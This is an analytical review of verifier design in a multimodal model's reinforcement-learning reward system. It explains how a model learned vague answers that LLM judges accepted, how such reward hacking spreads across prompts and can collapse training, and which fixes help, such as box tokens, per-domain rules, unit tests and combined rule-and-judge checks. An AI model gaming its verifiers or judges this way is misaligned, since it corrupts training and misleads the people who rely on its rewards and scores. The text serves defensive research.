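The first concerns prompts that are too hard for the model to solve. With an accurate verifier, these have no effect on training. But if 5% of the model's responses were vague and the judge always accepted them, the chance that a group of eight contained at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. About a third of these useless groups would then pass as informative, and everything the model learned from them would be wrong. If only one response in a group were accepted, it would also get the largest possible advantage.

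RLCS offers some protection against tricks that fool the verifier, because it favors prompts of medium difficulty and groups split evenly between answers scored right and wrong. But once a trick succeeds about half the time, the prompt fits both criteria, so RLCS favors it for training.

The second problem is that the same verifier determines the difficulty grades. As the vague answer spreads, a counting question that the model can't solve moves from "very hard" to "medium", and RLCS samples it more often. When nearly every rollout is vague, the question looks easy and RLCS samples it less. That limits further damage, but the model still can't solve the question. A verifier that rejects correct answers makes solvable questions look too hard. The difficulty labels from before training may slow these shifts.

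### Can one weak verifier bring down the whole run?

Hong and colleagues conclude that "any weak verifier can destabilize and collapse the entire training". For this to be true, damage must spread from prompts with a flawed verifier to prompts with a good one.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how wrong answers spread between prompts. They used a tiny network and 64 multiplication problems, so they could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer but kept the verifier's overall error rate constant.

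With GRPO, when each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points during training. When the same wrong answer earned a reward on all 64 problems, this share rose by about 66 points. Training on a problem raises an answer's probability if the answer is accepted there and lowers it otherwise, and these changes add up because the problems share parameters. In a related experiment with a different training algorithm, giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the effect.

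The answer "a correct number between 0 and 10" fits almost any question whose answer is a small count, so shared parameters would amplify this kind of error. A mistake in the reference answer to a single question would matter much less. This may explain how a trick spreads within a domain, though the network had only about 100,000 parameters and the results at both extremes depended on the size of the training steps.

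It explains the fall in STEM scores less well, because an accurate STEM verifier should have rejected vague answers and made them less likely. Something more general may have spread, such as less careful reasoning, but Hong and colleagues don't describe the model's STEM answers after step 150.

There is other evidence that a flawed verifier can hurt performance on tasks it doesn't grade. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Cai and colleagues (2025) in which uncorrected verifier errors lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions outside the training task, from 73.9 to 43.9. In more controlled tests of vision-language models, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports reward hacking rates of up to 48.1% when the reward depends only on the final answer. Larger models hacked less, but size alone didn't solve the problem.

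However, "any weak verifier" is too strong if it means that every flaw is a serious threat. Gupta and Joshi conclude that exploitable false positives can cause plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Even flaws that look exploitable are sometimes harmless. In one study they cite, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems was essentially unchanged. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, although all ten used the same flawed judge and differed only in their random seed. Most of this evidence comes from text-only mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

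That variation between seeds is a good reason not to rely on a single run, but Hong and colleagues show only one. They blame the multi-image verifier for the collapse, but the single-image verifier was flawed too. They don't show a matching run with two working verifiers, so they can't rule out other causes of collapse they mention elsewhere, such as poor fine-tuning data. Repairing one verifier at a time and repeating each run with several seeds would have shown whether the multi-image verifier was responsible.

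## How the reward system was hardened

To prevent such failures, the team gave each domain its own verifier and put the steps that every domain needs, such as finding the final answer, into shared code.

Suppose a prompt shows a bar chart and asks for the 2023 sales figure. The reference answer is 43. The model writes its reasoning and a short answer, with 43.0 between the two box tokens. The system checks that the response contains exactly one boxed answer and extracts its text. The prompt is labeled as a chart question, so the chart verifier compares 43.0 with 43 as numbers and finds them equal. A style check scans the reasoning and the answer for long repetitions and heavy mixing of Chinese and English. It finds neither, so the response earns a reward of 1.

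*GLM-4.1V-Thinking* doesn't specify the order in which the system runs these checks, or what happens when a correct answer fails the style check. For open-ended prompts, the system passes the whole answer section to the reward model instead.

### Finding the final answer

A good verifier is useless if it receives the wrong text. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction step alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

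One option is to have a language model extract the answer from the response, so the trained model can write naturally without marking its answer. The team found that this works well when the answer is a single number or has a fixed format, because the extraction prompt is easy to write. Training on all domains at once produces a much wider range of answers, including coordinates, transcribed text and commands for operating a screen. The extractor often made mistakes on these, and each mistake could lead to a wrong reward.

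It also worked poorly when the answer section became very long or started to loop. A response that alternates between 12 and 14 for several pages has no clear final answer, but if the extractor happens to pick the correct number, the model is rewarded anyway.

The other option is to have the model mark where its answer is. Many earlier projects used `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a formula. A program can easily read `\boxed{43}`, but the answer to a screen-operation task is a function call, which may itself contain curly brackets. If the program stops at the first closing bracket, it may cut the call short. Counting opening and closing brackets avoids this problem but fails if the call includes an instruction to type a single bracket into a text field.

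The team instead added two box tokens to the model's vocabulary, one to open the answer and one to close it. Each is a single unit rather than a string of ordinary characters, so a bracket inside the answer can't be confused with the closing marker. The program can now find the answer without interpreting it, so it doesn't need an extractor model.

This only works if the model uses the tokens reliably. The team strongly recommends teaching the format fully during supervised fine-tuning, because frequent format errors during reinforcement learning can destabilize training. A likely reason is that a low score could then come from either a wrong answer or a missing token.

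Box tokens mark where the answer is but don't restrict its content, so the model can write "a correct number between 0 and 10" in the box instead of a specific number such as "7".

Rewriting multiple-choice questions as fill-in questions also protects curriculum sampling from lucky guesses. If the model guesses among four options in each of eight rollouts, the chance that at least one guess is correct is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Most groups for questions the model can't solve would therefore look informative. However, fill-in questions are harder to mark. A program can compare two letters, but a short phrase may have many correct wordings and may require an LLM judge.

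### A verifier for each domain

The table summarizes the verifiers in the January 2026 version of *GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, which also covers the larger models. The team presents these verifiers as a selection rather than a full list.

| Domain | What a fixed rule checks | When an LLM judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers, within a tolerance; exact match for other answers | Non-numeric answers |
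| Physics and chemistry | As in mathematics | Answers with physical or chemical units |
| Charts | Numbers, within a tolerance, except years; exact match for text | Text without an exact match |
| Text recognition | Number of character edits | Never |
| Long documents | Nothing | Always |
| General image questions | Exact match | When the exact match fails |
| Guessing a photo's location | Nothing | Always |
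| Grounding | Overlap between boxes | Never |
| Spatial reasoning | Exact match | When the exact match fails |
| Screen operation | Type of action and overlap between boxes; exact match for questions | Questions that need a comparison of meaning |
| Video | Exact match | Answers that need a comparison of meaning |

The code that the team released in July 2025, Zhipu AI's *VLM Reward System*, divides the domains differently. It has separate verifiers for biology, geography, liberal arts, counting and questions about several images, as well as for three benchmarks of phone, web and desktop operation. The team blamed an untuned multi-image verifier for the collapsed run.

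Different domains need different rules because the same answer can be right in one and wrong in another. If the reference is 43 and the model answers 43.0, the mathematics verifier gives full reward, because the numbers are equal. In text recognition, the task is to copy what the image shows, and the reward is

$$1 - \frac{d(a, r)}{\max(|a|, |r|)}$$

where d(a, r) is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer a into the reference r, and |a| and |r| are their lengths. Turning "43.0" into "43" takes two deletions, and the longer string has four characters, so the reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

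Years in charts are probably an exception because a tolerance suited to quantities is far too loose for dates. With a 1% tolerance, 2010 would pass as correct when the reference is 2020. Large whole numbers raise the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

The grounding verifier measures the overlap of two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The reward is the fraction of boxes whose overlap exceeds a threshold.

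The team doesn't say whether "total boxes" means the model's boxes or those in the reference answer, and each reading leaves a possible loophole. Suppose an image contains four cars. If the total counts the model's boxes, the model can earn full reward by drawing one box around the easiest car. If it counts the reference boxes, the model may be able to draw many extra boxes without a penalty. The code may prevent both with checks that aren't in the formula.

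### Format checks, style checks and tests

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a description, have no final answer to extract, so the format check gives a minimal reward to any response with box tokens in its answer section. Without this penalty, the model might use box tokens in these tasks too, because many other tasks require them.

The style check gives a low reward to responses that mix Chinese and English extensively or repeat large blocks of text. It covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so a model can't get full reward for a correct boxed answer if its reasoning has these problems. The system uses both fixed rules and models for these checks.

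These penalties have not eliminated the problems. *GLM-V* reports that a later version somewhat reduced repetitive reasoning and formatting errors, but that the model may still overthink or repeat itself, especially on complex prompts. It also sometimes restates its answer at the end.

The team recommends unit tests for every verifier. A unit test runs a small piece of code on a fixed input and checks for the expected result. For a counting verifier with the reference answer "7", one test could check that the response "a correct number between 0 and 10" receives a reward of 0, and another that "7.0" receives a reward of 1. The team advises basing the tests on the kinds of outputs that occur in each domain and revising the verifier until it passes them.

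Tests written before training can miss tricks that the model develops later, as it did with the vague answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model generating them became stronger. That verifier had no reference answers, so the GLM verifiers may stay more accurate. It still makes sense to keep adding tests from recent rollouts, particularly those that earned a high reward in an unusual way.

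According to *GLM-V*, the reward system's code was released on 16 July 2025, 15 days after the model. The program takes a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns a reward between 0 and 1. It includes a test suite, and other developers can change its settings and use it in their own training.

### How a vague answer can still reach a judge

Several verifiers try an exact match first and use an LLM judge only if the match fails. This saves computation and avoids judge errors on answers that are obviously right. It does not stop vague answers, which never match the reference exactly and so always go to the judge.

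Both of the team's examples could reach an LLM judge. The answer to a general counting question goes to the judge if the exact match fails, unless a dedicated counting verifier handles it. The relativity question asks for a speed, and the physics verifier sends answers with units to a judge. Even in mathematics, the example configuration in Zhipu AI's code turns on a setting that lets an LLM judge decide when the rule fails.

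Whether a range or description is accepted as an answer depends on the judge. *GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports using custom judge prompts for different domains but doesn't quote them or say whether they tell the judge to reject such answers. An obvious improvement would be a prompt that requires the same specific value, not just a compatible one.

A study of text-only mathematics, cited by Gupta and Joshi, gives a sense of the trade-off. On the MATH-500 problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

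If the LLM verifier decided whenever the rule found no match, and its error rates stayed the same on those answers, the combined system would reject only about 1.7% of correct answers (0.104 × 0.162). But every wrong answer would still reach the LLM verifier, which would accept 33.6% of them. Random errors scale the training signal by a factor J, which would fall from 0.90 with the rule alone to about 0.65. The fallback would therefore weaken the signal overall, and the extra errors would be false positives, which a model may learn to exploit.

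A judge is still worth keeping because rule-based checkers reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. In another study they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Repairing such false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. GLM's system covers many subjects, so it would probably reject many correct answers if it relied only on fixed rules.

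A more targeted fix would be to check the answer's type before calling the judge. If the reference is a number, the boxed text would have to contain a single number, with a unit if necessary. This would block both of the team's examples, but it would occasionally reject a correct answer such as "seven" unless the program converted number words first. It would not help with long documents, where the correct answer is often a phrase and a judge always decides.

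The team doesn't report, even in the appendices, how often the model exploited the verifiers before and after these changes. The closest evidence is a general remark that better reward design and better fine-tuning data made training more stable in later versions, which doesn't separate the effects of the two.

The final benchmark scores don't fully show whether the model became more accurate. The team uses GPT-4o for benchmarks that need a language model to extract or score answers, and GPT-4o can accept empty or vague responses. A model that had learned to fool judges could therefore score higher on those benchmarks without becoming more accurate.

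### Requiring both a rule and a judge

A fallback accepts an answer if either the rule or the judge accepts it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a verifier that requires both to pass. The benchmark tests AI agents on tasks in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference list.

Fixed rules check that the agent used the right tools the right number of times and that fields such as identification numbers match exactly. The agent must also complete every required action, follow the required order if there is one, and meet time limits. An LLM judge assesses only flexible text, such as the body of a message, so a persuasive message can't make up for the wrong recipient. The verifier also includes extra checks against attempts to fool it.

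Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 hand-labeled attempts. Its verdicts matched the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for an LLM judge working alone. The verifier accepted 95% of the successful attempts, and the judge accepted 83%. Of the attempts the verifier accepted, 99% were truly successful, compared with 53% for the judge. These figures imply that the judge alone approved about a third of the failed attempts, and the full verifier fewer than 1%.

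This is good evidence for limiting what a judge decides, though the test doesn't show how much the extra checks contributed. It also measures accuracy on a fixed set of attempts, so it doesn't show how well the verifier would resist a model that trains against it for hundreds of steps. Lyu and colleagues found that more accurate mathematics judges aren't always harder to exploit.

GLM could do the same for answers with several parts. For example, a physics verifier could check the number and unit by rule and leave only unusual notation to the judge. A short free-text answer has fewer parts to check by rule, so the choice of judge matters more.

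Some judges are easier to fool than others. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, simple patterns fooled verifiers up to 77.9% of the time when the verifiers wrote out a verdict, while verifiers that directly output a score stayed robust. In a study of code generation, training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one. But larger judges aren't reliably harder to fool with empty responses. Adding more judges also helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

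GLM-5V-Turbo runs the reward system as a separate service and tracks the reward and pass@k for each data source. This should make it easier to notice unusual results in one domain that an average over more than 30 task categories could hide. However, if pass@k comes from the same verifier as the reward, both will rise when the model learns to exploit that verifier. Someone still has to read a sample of the accepted answers or check them independently.

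### Correct answers with bad reasoning

Even a verifier that never misjudges a final answer can reward bad reasoning. *GLM-4.1V-Thinking* acknowledges that reinforcement learning doesn't consistently improve the model's reasoning, and that the model sometimes reaches a correct answer through incorrect steps. Because the verifiers mainly check the final answer, training can reinforce those steps, including made-up ones.

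The team also notes that cluttered images and hidden objects can lead the model to guess instead of reasoning from what it sees. A model that estimates a typical number of bottles on a shelf will sometimes be right, and the verifier can't then distinguish the estimate from a careful count. Lucky guesses are rarer on fill-in questions but still possible, especially when the answer is a small number. *GLM-V* still lists counting accuracy among the model's known weaknesses.

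The team aims to fix this by scoring the reasoning as well, but a model that scores individual steps can have exploitable flaws of its own. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 43% of the reward gained by training against such a model disappeared when researchers rephrased the responses. The training had partly taught the model to write in a style that scored well. In another experiment, using a step-scoring model to provide the reward lowered accuracy on grade-school word problems from 71.11% to 31.16%.

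The team also regards reward hacking on subjective tasks as unsolved. Without a reference answer, the reward depends entirely on the reward model's preferences. Breaking a request into separate requirements may avoid part of the problem. If a user asks for a product description under 100 words that includes the price, a program can check the length and the price, leaving only the quality of the writing for a model to score. The trained model could still exploit any consistent bias in that score.
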